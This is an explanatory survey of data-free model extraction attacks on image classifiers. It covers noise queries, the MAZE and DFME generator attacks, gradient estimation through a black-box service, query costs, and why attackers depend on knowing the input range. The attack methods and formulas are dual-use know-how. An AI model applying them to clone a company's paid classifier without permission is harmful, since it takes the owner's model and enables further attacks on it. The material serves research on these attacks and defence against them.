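# Data-free model extraction and the input range: why attacks on image classifiers depend on knowing pixel values

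## Copying a classifier through its answers, and the scale on which it reads inputs

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which someone sends inputs to a machine-learning model, collects its outputs, and uses them to train a copy. The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on attacking image classifiers. Some of these attacks use computer-generated patterns instead of photographs, and the copy can still come close to the original. The same procedure may not work against a classifier of blood tests, because the attacker doesn't know what values a blood test takes.

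The attack normally targets a prediction service, where a company hosts a model and customers pay per query to send it inputs over the internet, without access to its internals. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, describe the attack in two steps. The attacker first queries the victim model (the classifier to be copied) with a set of inputs and records each answer. The attacker then trains a clone model on these pairs of inputs and answers until its answers match the victim's. The clone need not share the victim's design. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one, and they argue that the attacker needs only a general idea of what sort of network suits the task.

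For very simple models, the attacker can do the second step with algebra instead of training. A logistic regression on d features returns the confidence 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). The logarithm of the odds is w·x + β, which is linear in the d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on models they had trained on Amazon's service, and recovered an exact copy of one with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Almost any inputs will work, on any scale, as long as the confidence does not round to 0 or 1. This shortcut seldom works on deep networks, where the quality of the clone depends heavily on which inputs the attacker sends.

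One reason to copy a classifier is to stop paying for queries. Tramèr and colleagues found that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries in 2016. Kariyappa and colleagues give their attack a default query budget, the most queries it may send, of 30 million, which would cost $15,000 at that price. That is much less than the cost of building a million-dollar victim, but more than the cost of building a ten-thousand-dollar one. Other attackers want the copy to help with further attacks. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can look for messages that pass it without the owner noticing the attempts, and a copy may also leak information about people whose records were used to train the victim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

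How much an attacker learns from each query depends on whether the classifier returns a hard label, which is only the top class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 show that the input lies close to the border between two classes, which can't be seen from the top class alone. Withholding the probabilities increases the number of queries needed for extraction but does not prevent it. The label-only attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks, which used the probabilities.

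### Judging the copy

Papers on model extraction often use three measures. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Relative accuracy is the clone's accuracy divided by the victim's. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share of test examples on which clone and victim give the same class, right or wrong.

Suppose a victim sorts 100 blood samples into healthy and diseased and gets 90 right. A clone that also gets 90 right, but gets ten different samples wrong, has an accuracy of 90% and a relative accuracy of 1.0. Its fidelity is only 80%, because the two models disagree on the victim's ten mistakes and the clone's ten. A second clone repeats all ten of the victim's mistakes and adds five of its own. Its accuracy is 85% and its relative accuracy is 0.94, but its fidelity is 95%. A thief who wants a working product would choose the first clone, but someone planning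 to make the victim misclassify inputs would choose the second because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's errors.

The two accuracies therefore give only a range for fidelity, from their sum minus 1 to 1 minus their difference. Truong and colleagues report 96.2% accuracy for a victim trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 95.2% for its clone. The clone's relative accuracy is 0.99, but its fidelity could be anywhere from 91.4% to 99.0%.

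Relative accuracy also needs to be compared with chance. If the victim is 90% accurate, random guessing gives a relative accuracy of 0.11 with ten equally common classes and 0.56 with two. A score of 0.6 is therefore well above chance on a ten-class image task but barely above it on a two-class medical one. This matters because image benchmarks tend to have ten classes or more, while tabular ones often have two. (Tabular data are records made of separate features, such as age or blood pressure, each with its own unit.) Terminology also varies. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean fidelity, which is agreement with the victim.

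Researchers use all of these measures, but an attacker may be unable to compute them. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, observe that a clone's accuracy can rise and fall during an attack, and that an attacker without realistic test data cannot tell which version of the clone was most accurate.

### What the attacker starts with

Attacks differ most in the data used to create the queries. In some, the attacker has some data of the same kind as the victim's. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers of tabular data in this way. The attacker starts with one or five real records per class and, in the main comparison, uses another tenth of the dataset to estimate where each feature's values lie. Even a few real records provide a starting point for the queries and reveal the units and rough spread of every feature, so the problem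 of scale hardly arises.

Other attackers use substitute data, which are real examples from another source. Truong and colleagues measured how much the choice of data matters. Their victim, trained on the small object photographs of CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 95.5%. Queries from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy. The best clone reached 66.6% with the house numbers of SVHN and 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Poorly matched images make poor queries, but their pixel values are still on the scale the victim takes as input. A table of house prices would not give an attacker values on the right scale for a blood-test classifier.

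A data-free attack uses no real examples from the victim's task. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some researchers reserve the term for attacks that involve no real data at any stage, while others allow real images for building the program that generates the queries, as long as the clone never trains on them. Their review uses the looser definition. Under either definition, data-free attacks usually take millions of queries, at least 100 for every example in the victim's training set, whereas most experiments in the papers reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries in total.

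In the data-free set-up of Kariyappa and colleagues, the attacker still knows the shape of the input, which for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. The attacker also knows the number of classes, that the answers are soft labels, and the input range, which is the interval in which valid values lie. Here that interval is −1 to 1, and Truong and colleagues use the same one. Most of this is easy to learn in practice, because the service has to tell its customers what shape of input to send, and a single soft label shows both the form of the answer and the number of classes. The range is harder to learn, because a list of probabilities doesn't show whether the input values were sensible. This hasn't been a problem for images because of how computers store them.

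### From pixel values to network inputs

In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a grey image is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), giving 2⁸ = 256 levels. A colour pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. Neural networks generally train better on small numbers of similar size, so a program rescales the pixel values first. Dividing by 255 gives values from 0 to 1, and then doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives values from −1 to 1. A pixel value of 51 becomes 0.2 on the first scale and −0.6 on the second.

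This rescaling is a case of normalisation, and two formulas cover most of what practitioners do. Min–max normalisation computes

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the smallest and largest values of the feature. Standardisation computes

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. Min–max normalisation puts every training example between 0 and 1, although a later example can fall outside. Standardised values have no fixed limits, but for most features the bulk of them lies within a few units of zero.

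Images differ from other data in where the scaling constants come from. The file format sets a pixel's min to 0 and its max to 255, whatever the image shows. Some image classifiers standardise with a mean and deviation from their own training set, but even then the attacker knows that the raw pixel lay between 0 and 255. No file format sets the constants for a blood-pressure reading, so the model's owner computes min and max, or μ and σ, from training records that the attacker has never seen. If those records ran from 90 to 190 with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 15, a reading of 140 would become 0.5 under min-max scaling and 1.0 under standardisation. Another hospital's records would give different values for the same reading.

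Not knowing the input range is mainly a problem for an attacker when the service rescales the inputs itself. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish indirect queries, where the service accepts raw inputs and prepares them, from direct queries, where the customer prepares the inputs before sending them. They give scaling as one example of this preparation. With raw inputs, the attacker does not need the victim's scaling constants, because the service applies them, but has to send plausible values in the right units. Plausible values are much easier to guess when the service expects normalised inputs. If the attacker knows that the owner used min–max normalisation, any value from 0 to 1 is reasonable for any numerical feature, even one whose meaning the attacker does not know. The clone will also take normalised inputs, so the attacker needs the constants to run it on a real patient. The owner has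 probably supplied them, though, since customers have to normalise their own data.

Input ranges are much harder to guess for a patient record than for an image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, all between 0 and 255. A patient record might have only five: an age of 54, a body-mass index of 31, a blood pressure of 80, an insulin level of 90 and a glucose level of 148. Each has its own range, and knowing one does not help an attacker guess the next. Units can also vary. The glucose level here is in milligrams per decilitre, and a laboratory that uses millimoles per litre would enter about 8.2 for the same blood. An attacker who fills every field with a number between 0 and 1 would submit an age below one year and a blood pressure near zero.

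*First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an attack on tabular data called TEMPEST, criticises earlier data-free attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the input range. It gives that range as 0 to 1, whereas the two earlier papers state −1 to 1, but the objection holds for either interval. *TabKD* (2026), which also deals with copying tabular models, names two other obstacles, the mixture of feature types and the popularity of tree-based models, which give an attacker no gradients to follow. A decision tree does not need normalised inputs, but the attacker still has to send values on both sides of its cut-off points, and so has to know roughly where they are.

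The criticism is that data-free attacks on image classifiers assume a known input scale, which most other kinds of data do not provide.

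## Attacks that query with random noise

The simplest data-free attack draws every pixel at random from the valid interval, sends the noise to the victim, and trains a clone on the victim's outputs. The attacker needs to know only the shape of the input and the interval. This attack has worked well on a few classifiers of small, simple pictures, but on others the clone has done no better than guessing, so knowing the input range is not always enough to copy an image classifier.

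### Copying a digit classifier with black and white noise

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, report discovering by chance that noise alone could produce a working copy of a digit classifier. Their victim was a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It had two layers of 3-by-3 filters followed by two ordinary layers, and it returned soft labels for ten classes. The attacker had no pictures and did not know what the victim was for, but knew its architecture, that an input was 28 by 28 pixels, and that each pixel lay between 0 and 1. The attacker could make unlimited queries.

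Roberts and colleagues generated 600,000 images in which every pixel was either 0 (black) or 1 (white), chosen independently of the others (Bernoulli noise). The probability of a 1 was 0.01 in the first 60,000 images, 0.11 in the next 60,000, and so on up to 0.91. An image has 784 pixels, so on average about 8 were white at the lowest probability and 713 at the highest. The victim then labelled all the images, which would have cost $300 at Google's 2016 price.

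Roberts and colleagues gave the clone the victim's architecture and trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They removed dropout because they wanted the clone to fit the victim's answers as closely as possible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise its examples. They also gave more weight to rare classes, because the victim's answers to noise were very uneven. Only 198 of the 600,000 images had the digit 6 as their top class.

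They repeated the attack on four datasets with ten classes each:

| Dataset | Content | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy | Relative accuracy | Noise images in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 99.03% | 95.93% | 0.97 | 198 |
| KMNIST | handwritten Japanese characters | 94.79% | 81.18% | 0.86 | 272 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 92.16% | 75.31% | 0.82 | 12 |
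| notMNIST | letters A to J in many typefaces | 88.62% | 10.47% | 0.12 | 3,950 |

The MNIST clone learned far more about the digit 6 than expected from 198 examples. About a tenth of the test digits are 6s, so a clone that missed all of them would score at most about 90%. To reach 95.93%, it must have recognised more than half of them. Soft labels probably explain this, since they show how the probability of a 6 changes even among images whose top class is another digit, such as 3.

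Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, tested this idea with real pictures. They queried a Fashion-MNIST victim with pictures from only two of its ten classes, and the clone still recognised 68.7% of test pictures from the other eight. When they also removed every picture for which the victim gave a missing class more than 10% confidence, the figure fell to 16.9%. Having fewer pictures may account for part of the drop, but the clone had evidently learned a lot from small probabilities.

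The Fashion-MNIST attack shows the effect of very rare classes. Only 12 noise images had "sneaker" as their top class, and the clone classified most shoes as sandals. On notMNIST, the noise images were spread much more evenly across the classes, but the clone still assigned nearly every letter to the same class, so a good spread was not enough to make the attack work.

### Noise inside the range and outside it

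In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Roberts and colleagues compared five kinds of noise, using about 60,000 images and 10 epochs of training. The two middle columns of the table below follow from the definitions of the distributions. The standard deviation measures how widely the pixel values spread.

| Noise | Pixels outside 0 to 1 | Standard deviation | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | none | 0.29 | 11.72% |
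| Standard normal | 66% | 1.00 | 68.79% |
| Standard Gumbel (skewed towards high values) | 68% | 1.28 | 70.03% |
| Bernoulli, half the pixels white | none | 0.50 | 76.58% |
| Ising (neighbouring pixels related) | none | 0.50 | 98.02% |

The clone trained on uniform noise barely beat guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy, even though all the noise was within the valid range. The clone trained on normally distributed noise reached 68.79%, even though two-thirds of the pixels were outside the range, some darker than black and others brighter than white. Staying within the range is therefore not enough for this attack to succeed, and leaving it does not always make the attack fail. But nearly all the normal values lay between −3 and 3, so they were still roughly the right size. The result is only weak evidence about queries that are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

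Roberts and colleagues do not explain why uniform noise did so badly, but one possible reason is low contrast. A 3-by-3 filter combines nine pixels, and the average of nine uniform values lies between 0.4 and 0.6 about 70% of the time. Black and white pixels spread almost twice as widely. Uniform-noise images may all look like much the same grey to the network, in which case the victim's outputs would hardly vary and the clone would have little to learn from.

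Contrast cannot explain the whole ranking, because normal and Gumbel noise spread more widely than Bernoulli noise and did slightly worse. Their invalid values may have reduced their performance. Bernoulli noise may also have had an advantage because MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white. The experiment changed range, contrast and type of value together, so it can't separate these effects. It was also short, and uniform noise might have done better with more images and longer training.

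### Why neighbouring pixels matter

In the first four kinds of noise, each pixel is independent of the others. In a real picture, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, because most of them belong to the same stroke, object or background. This is called spatial correlation. The Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, is a simple way to add it to noise. Each pixel x is −1 or 1, and in the usual form of the model the probability of an image is proportional to

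exp(β Σ xᵢxⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. A pair with equal values adds β to the exponent, and a pair with different values subtracts β. (Roberts and colleagues print a minus sign before β, which would favour unlike neighbours if taken literally, but they describe the model as a way to imitate the correlation in real images.)

With β = 0 the pixels are independent, which is the same as Bernoulli noise with half the pixels white. With β = 0.3, an isolated pair of neighbours is 1.8 times as likely to match as to differ, and the image contains small clumps of black and white. With β = 0.8 the ratio is about 5. These effects add up across a large grid, and above a β of about 0.44 most of the image tends towards a single colour.

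Ising noise, rescaled to 0 and 1, brought the clone to 98.02% accuracy, about one percentage point below the victim. The main attack reached 95.93% with roughly ten times as many images. Roberts and colleagues conjecture that spatial correlation explains the improvement. The comparison does not settle this, because their Ising set mixed ten values of β, and images with a high β also differ more from one another in overall brightness, which may have helped.

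They also trained clones on one value of β at a time, with 7,000 images for each value. Accuracy was highest at β = 0.3 for MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and at β = 0.8 for notMNIST. They take this as a sign that the datasets differ in how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. Many notMNIST letters are thick, solid shapes, which would explain a stronger correlation.

This result also weakens their proposal to measure a dataset's complexity by the clone's relative accuracy under the noise attack. notMNIST came last by a wide margin in the main experiment, but perhaps only because the independent pixels used there suited it worst.

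### Deeper networks and colour photographs

Kariyappa and colleagues included a noise attack as a baseline for their method. They drew each pixel uniformly from −1 to 1, the valid range for their victims, and trained a 22-layer clone without assuming the attacker knew the victim's architecture. On the house numbers of SVHN, the clone reached 77.68% accuracy, against 95.25% for the victim. It reached 37.59% on Fashion-MNIST, against 91.04%; 18.61% on GTSRB, a set of photographed traffic signs with 43 classes, against 97.43%; and 10.00% on CIFAR-10, against 92.26%.

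Noise did surprisingly well on SVHN compared with an older attack that makes small changes to 100 real pictures of house numbers. That attack reached only 17.16%. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute such results to queries that stay too close to the starting pictures. Valid, realistic inputs can be worse than noise if they are too similar to each other.

Truong and colleagues used a different kind of noise, drawing each pixel from a standard normal distribution, and found a similar contrast between datasets. With at most 50,000 different queries, the clone reached 84.1% on SVHN and 10.0% on CIFAR-10. The victims took normalised inputs, but the paper does not specify the normalisation for this experiment. If it was standardisation, the noise had the same mean and spread as real pixels, but if it was scaling to between −1 and 1, about a third of the noise values were out of range.

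The CIFAR-10 test set has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so a clone that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10%. Both clones may have done this, which would make sense if the victims had classified nearly all the noise as one class.

Truong and colleagues suggest that noise queries can copy a street-digit classifier because recognising digits is a simpler task, whose underlying features a network can learn even from random inputs. They did not test this hypothesis separately. The design of both experiments gives it some support, because each used the same architecture for its SVHN and CIFAR-10 victims, so the difference must come from the data and what the network learned from them. But "simple" cannot just mean that the victim is accurate, since the traffic-sign victim was more accurate than the SVHN victim and noise produced a far worse copy of it.

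Research on distillation offers further explanations. In distillation, the owner of a large network trains a smaller one to match its outputs, much as in model extraction but with full access to the large network. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) found that Gaussian noise (noise drawn from a normal distribution) could teach small, shallow parts of a network but not a whole deep network at once, and attributed this to the complexity of the functions that deep networks compute.

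Depth could matter because a network's first filters cover small patches, while later layers respond to larger shapes. In Bernoulli noise with half the pixels white, any particular 3-by-3 pattern appears about once in every 28-by-28 image, so noise exercises the first filters well. Any particular 9-by-9 pattern practically never appears, so noise almost never contains the larger shapes that later layers respond to.

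*The Knowledge Within* (2019) points to batch normalisation, a layer in many deep networks that rescales signals using averages collected during training. If a network trains on noise, these averages come to describe noise, and the network can then fail on real pictures. This happens even though the noise has the same mean and variance as the original data, so setting the input scale correctly does not prevent it. The small network of Roberts and colleagues had no batch normalisation layers. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 clones were residual networks, which normally have them, yet the SVHN clones still learned from noise, so neither depth nor batch normalisation can be the whole explanation.

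Knowing the architecture also helps. Zhang and colleagues attacked Fashion-MNIST classifiers with white noise, using three architectures for both victim and clone. When the victim was LeNet, a small convolutional network, the clone reached 62.6% if it was also a LeNet, 23.6% if it was a simpler network without filters, and 25.1% if it was AlexNet, a larger convolutional network. For each victim, the clone with the same architecture did best, although AlexNet's best clone reached only 23.7%. This may partly explain why Roberts and colleagues, whose attacker knew the architecture, reached 75.31% on Fashion-MNIST, while Kariyappa and colleagues, who copied a LeNet into a very different network, reached 37.59%. The two attacks also used different noise.

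### Noise in later work

The noise attacks above date from 2019 to 2021. Later work uses noise mainly as a baseline, and comparisons with other artificial images support the view that structure matters. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) trained students on abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs. On CIFAR-10, the resulting student came within 2% of one trained on the original photographs. Students trained on noise or on "dead leaves" images, which consist of overlapping random shapes, did much worse. *IDeaL* (2026) found Gaussian noise much weaker than dead leaves. In distillation the owner knows the correct input scale, so these differences must come from something else in the images.

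A student network can learn more from noise when it starts from the same weights as its teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an experiment, introduced by Cloud and colleagues, on a digit classifier with extra outputs unrelated to its task. A student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce only these extra outputs on inputs such as Gaussian noise, then classifies real digits well above chance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that accuracy in the original experiment was over 50% with three extra outputs. An attacker would not normally know the victim's starting weights, so model extraction is a much less favourable setting.

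Few attacks on image classifiers now rely on plain noise. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, list 44 papers on copying such classifiers, and only one of them uses noise directly as queries. In their own data-free attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, they queried with 45,000 pictures made with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and received only hard labels. Their 18-layer clones reached between 74% and 79%, compared with 10% for the earlier noise attacks. Part of this difference comes from the clones' starting weights, which had been trained on a large collection of real photographs.

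An attacker without such resources can start from noise and improve it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a clone trained on 10,000 uniform-noise queries reached 32.9% accuracy. When they used the clone's gradients to adjust each noise image towards a chosen answer before sending it, accuracy rose to 54.7% with the same number of queries. Most other data-free attacks train a second network to produce the queries.

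## Attacks that train an image generator

A generator is a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker sends the image to the victim and uses the answer to train the clone and to make the generator's later images more informative. Kariyappa and colleagues developed a version of this attack called MAZE, and Truong and colleagues developed another, DFME, at about the same time. Both attacks copied CIFAR-10 classifiers without any real pictures, whereas clones trained on noise had done no better than guessing. Both also rely on a known pixel range, which the attacker builds into the generator before sending the first query.

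### A contest between generator and clone

An image on which clone and victim already agree teaches the clone very little. The attacker therefore trains the generator to produce images on which the two models disagree, and trains the clone to match the victim on those same images. Truong and colleagues write the contest as

min_S max_G E[ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

Here z is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and V and S are the victim and the clone (S for student). L measures how much their outputs differ, and E is the average over many draws of z. Training adjusts the clone's weights to reduce this average and the generator's weights to increase it.

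Suppose the clone of an animal classifier confuses cats with dogs but recognises horses well. The clone and the victim will disagree most on images that the victim confidently labels as a cat or a dog, so training pushes the generator towards such images. Once the clone has learned the difference, the two models no longer disagree much on those images, and the generator shifts to others that the clone still gets wrong.

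The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of real pictures. The generators in MAZE and DFME have no such collection, and their objective changes as the clone improves. Their images don't have to look like real things. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance to CIFAR-10 in the images their generator produced towards the end of an attack, and MAZE's images show no clear separation between object and background.

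An attack proceeds in rounds. In each round of MAZE, the attacker updates the generator once and then trains the clone on five batches of 128 new images. The attacker also trains the clone on ten batches of stored images from earlier rounds, using the victim's saved outputs for them, which requires no further queries. Without this step, called experience replay, the clone tends to match the victim less well on images that the generator no longer produces. Kariyappa and colleagues found that replay improved the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

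### Estimating a slope through a closed model

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss. This is straightforward for the clone, because the attacker can see all its weights and treats the victim's answer as a fixed target.

It is harder for the generator. A change in its weights changes the image, and a change in the image changes the victim's answer in a way that the attacker cannot calculate without seeing inside the victim. The chain rule of calculus separates the two steps:

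∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

where θ stands for the generator's weights and x for the image. The attacker owns the generator, so the second factor can be calculated exactly. Only the first factor, the slope of the loss with respect to the image, involves the victim.

Both attacks find that slope by zeroth-order gradient estimation, which means querying the victim with two nearby inputs and comparing the answers. They use the forward-difference formula

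g = (1/m) Σ d · [ L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x) ] / ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image, ε is a small step (0.001 in both papers), and u₁ to u_m are random directions of length 1. Each term measures how steeply the loss rises in one direction. The factor d compensates for how little of the full slope a single random direction captures on average.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the true slope is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. Stepping along the first pixel alone gives a slope of 3, which is multiplied by d = 2 to get the estimate (6, 0). Stepping along the second pixel gives (0, 8). These two estimates average to the correct answer, (3, 4). With 3,072 values and only a few random directions, the estimate is much rougher.

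Estimating the slope for the image involves only 3,072 values. The attacker could skip the chain rule by applying the same formula directly to the generator's weights, but a generator has millions of weights, and the number of queries needed for a good estimate grows with the number of values being estimated.

Kariyappa and colleagues give the cost of one round as

B(N_G(m + 1) + N_C)

queries, where B is the batch size, N_G the number of generator updates and N_C the number of clone updates that use new images. Each image in a generator update needs m + 1 answers, one for the image itself and one for each shifted copy. With their settings (B = 128, N_G = 1, N_C = 5 and m = 10), a round costs 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. The default budget of 30 million pays for about 14,600 rounds, and 69% of the queries go on training the generator.

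Truong and colleagues use far fewer queries to train the generator because they use a single direction (m = 1). They also update the generator only once for every five clone updates, so 71% of their queries train the clone. Over 20 million queries, their clone is trained on about 14 million new images, compared with about 9 million for MAZE's clone over 30 million queries.

A single random direction among 3,072 dimensions is a very poor estimate of the slope, since it is usually almost at right angles to the true one. But the formula always gives it the sign that points uphill. To test whether this was enough, Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, and the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 20%. With the sign left alone, an attack using one direction reached 85% after 10 million queries, while one using ten directions needed 20 million, so many rough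 steps worked better here than fewer careful ones.

Kariyappa and colleagues found something similar for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB, their clones got worse when they reduced m to 1. To measure how much accuracy the attack loses by estimating slopes, they also ran it with exact slopes taken from inside the victim. With 1.25 to 20 million queries, exact slopes improved accuracy by 3.8% on average. With 30 million, the difference was negligible.

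### Measuring disagreement

MAZE measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL = Σ Vᵢ log(Vᵢ / Sᵢ)

where Vᵢ and Sᵢ are the probabilities that victim and clone give to class i. It is zero when they match exactly. Truong and colleagues argue that this measure becomes a poor guide for the generator as the clone improves, because its slope almost disappears.

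Suppose the victim gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the clone outputs 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.037. If it outputs 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is 0.0005. The clone's error is ten times smaller, but the divergence is about 70 times smaller. When the two models nearly agree, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, which is almost flat near zero. The generator therefore gets very little gradient to train on, even though the clone still doesn't match the victim.

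DFME replaces the KL divergence with the L1 loss, Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|, where vᵢ and sᵢ are logits, a network's raw class scores before they are converted into probabilities. In the same example, this loss falls from 0.81 to 0.11, roughly in proportion to the error, so its slope does not fade as that of the KL divergence does. Truong and colleagues offer a mathematical justification but acknowledge that a rigorous proof would need further assumptions. Their experiments give more direct support. With everything else in DFME the same, switching from KL to L1 raised the clone's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN.

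A prediction service normally returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit plus a constant that is the same for every class but differs between images. Subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes this constant. For example, if the logits are 2, 0 and −2, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Their natural logarithms are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143, with a mean of −2.143. Subtracting that mean gives back 2, 0 and −2.

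This recovers the true logits only if their average is zero. In the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked, it was very nearly zero, and the average error was below 0.00002. When the attack used the logarithms without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

### How the generator uses the pixel range

The last operation in both generators is the hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(a) = (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)

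which squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1. An input of 0 gives 0, which is mid-grey. An input of 1 gives 0.76 and an input of 3 gives 0.995, which is almost white. However large the input, the output never passes 1. Even an untrained generator therefore produces only valid pixel values, and the attacker spends no queries on finding out what the valid values are.

Estimating the slope involves adding εuᵢ to the image, which could push a pixel that is already close to 1 over the limit. Kariyappa and colleagues require that queries "should have values that lie within the valid range, in our case [-1,1]", so they shift the numbers going into the tanh instead of the finished pixels. If a is the list of those numbers, the attacker compares the loss for tanh(a) with the loss for tanh(a + εuᵢ), and both images are valid. Truong and colleagues do the same, reasoning that a victim might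 accept only images within a set interval.

The overshoot would have been tiny. A step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 values changes a typical pixel by about 0.00002, roughly one four-hundredth of the gap between neighbouring 8-bit grey levels. This would hardly affect a network's output, so the precaution matters mainly if a service rejects any value outside the limits. The attacker's knowledge of the limits matters much more for keeping the whole image within the right interval.

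The tanh probably also helps by limiting the size of the generator's output, a benefit neither paper discusses. Many image networks are built from operations that are linear over large regions, so making an already large input ten times larger makes the logits roughly ten times larger too. The gap between the clone's logits and the victim's would tend to grow at the same rate. Without a limit, a generator could increase the disagreement just by producing larger numbers, which would teach the clone little about real pictures.

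The range also determines which inputs the clone learns to classify. During the attack, the clone and the victim receive the same numbers, so their units always match. Anyone who later uses the clone on photographs has to scale the photographs in the same way, which is easy for pixels.

In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, these are direct queries, because the generator's output goes into the victim without further preparation. The DFME paper gives −1 to 1 only as an example of an input domain and does not specify the normalisation, so the exact units are uncertain. If Truong and colleagues standardised CIFAR-10 with its own mean and standard deviation, black and white would lie near −2 and 2, and a generator limited to −1 to 1 would have used only the middle half of the available greys. The attack would then have succeeded without covering the full range, although it would still have started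 with values of about the right size.

Neither paper tests what happens when the attacker has the wrong interval. Kariyappa and colleagues vary the query budget, the number of directions, the use of replay and the accuracy of the slopes. Truong and colleagues vary the loss, the number of directions and the recovery of logits. All these experiments keep the tanh, so they can't show how much of the clone's accuracy depends on it.

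Adapting the generator to another known interval would be simple. For values between l and h, the last step becomes l + (h − l)(tanh(a) + 1)/2. One pair of limits covers every pixel in an image, whereas a patient record needs a pair for each feature.

### Results, and why the papers disagree

With 30 million queries and soft labels, MAZE produced clones that reached at least 91% of the victim's accuracy on all four datasets Kariyappa and colleagues tried. They compared it with KnockoffNets, an attack that uses substitute data.

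| Victim's dataset | Victim accuracy | MAZE clone | Relative accuracy | Clone from substitute pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 82.90% | 0.91 | 47.26% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 94.32% | 0.99 | 92.77% |
| GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% | 0.91 | 89.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 | 82.56% |

MAZE did better than the attack with substitute pictures on three of the four classifiers, but used far more queries. On the traffic-sign classifier, the substitute attack sent only the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set and produced a slightly better clone than MAZE did with 600 times as many queries. The substitute attack did badly on Fashion-MNIST, where its pictures were handwritten digits.

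Truong and colleagues attacked stronger victims with fewer queries. Their SVHN clone reached 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries. Their CIFAR-10 clone reached 88.1% with 20 million, which is 0.92 times the victim's 95.5%. At Google's 2016 price, the attacks would have cost $1,000 and $10,000, respectively. On the project's web page, they argue that models running on a user's own device are in more danger, because an attacker can usually make unlimited queries to them for free.

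Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAZE, working from the description in the paper because Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code. The reproduction reached only 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half the reported figure.

The two figures come from different tests. Kariyappa and colleagues used 30 million queries and a 22-layer clone to attack a 20-layer victim with 92.26% accuracy. The reproduction used 20 million queries to attack a 34-layer victim with 95.5% accuracy. The smaller budget explains some of the gap, since MAZE needed 30 million queries in its original results to reach a relative accuracy of 0.90 on CIFAR-10. But the reproduction reached only 0.48, so the budget is unlikely to explain all of it.

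The KL divergence doesn't fully explain the gap either, because DFME with that loss still reached 76.7%. On SVHN, the reproduction reached 91.1% with 2 million queries, better than DFME with the KL divergence. Its training settings may have been poorly chosen, in ways that matter more on a difficult dataset. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to such settings, and that their query budgets leave out the queries needed to find good ones.

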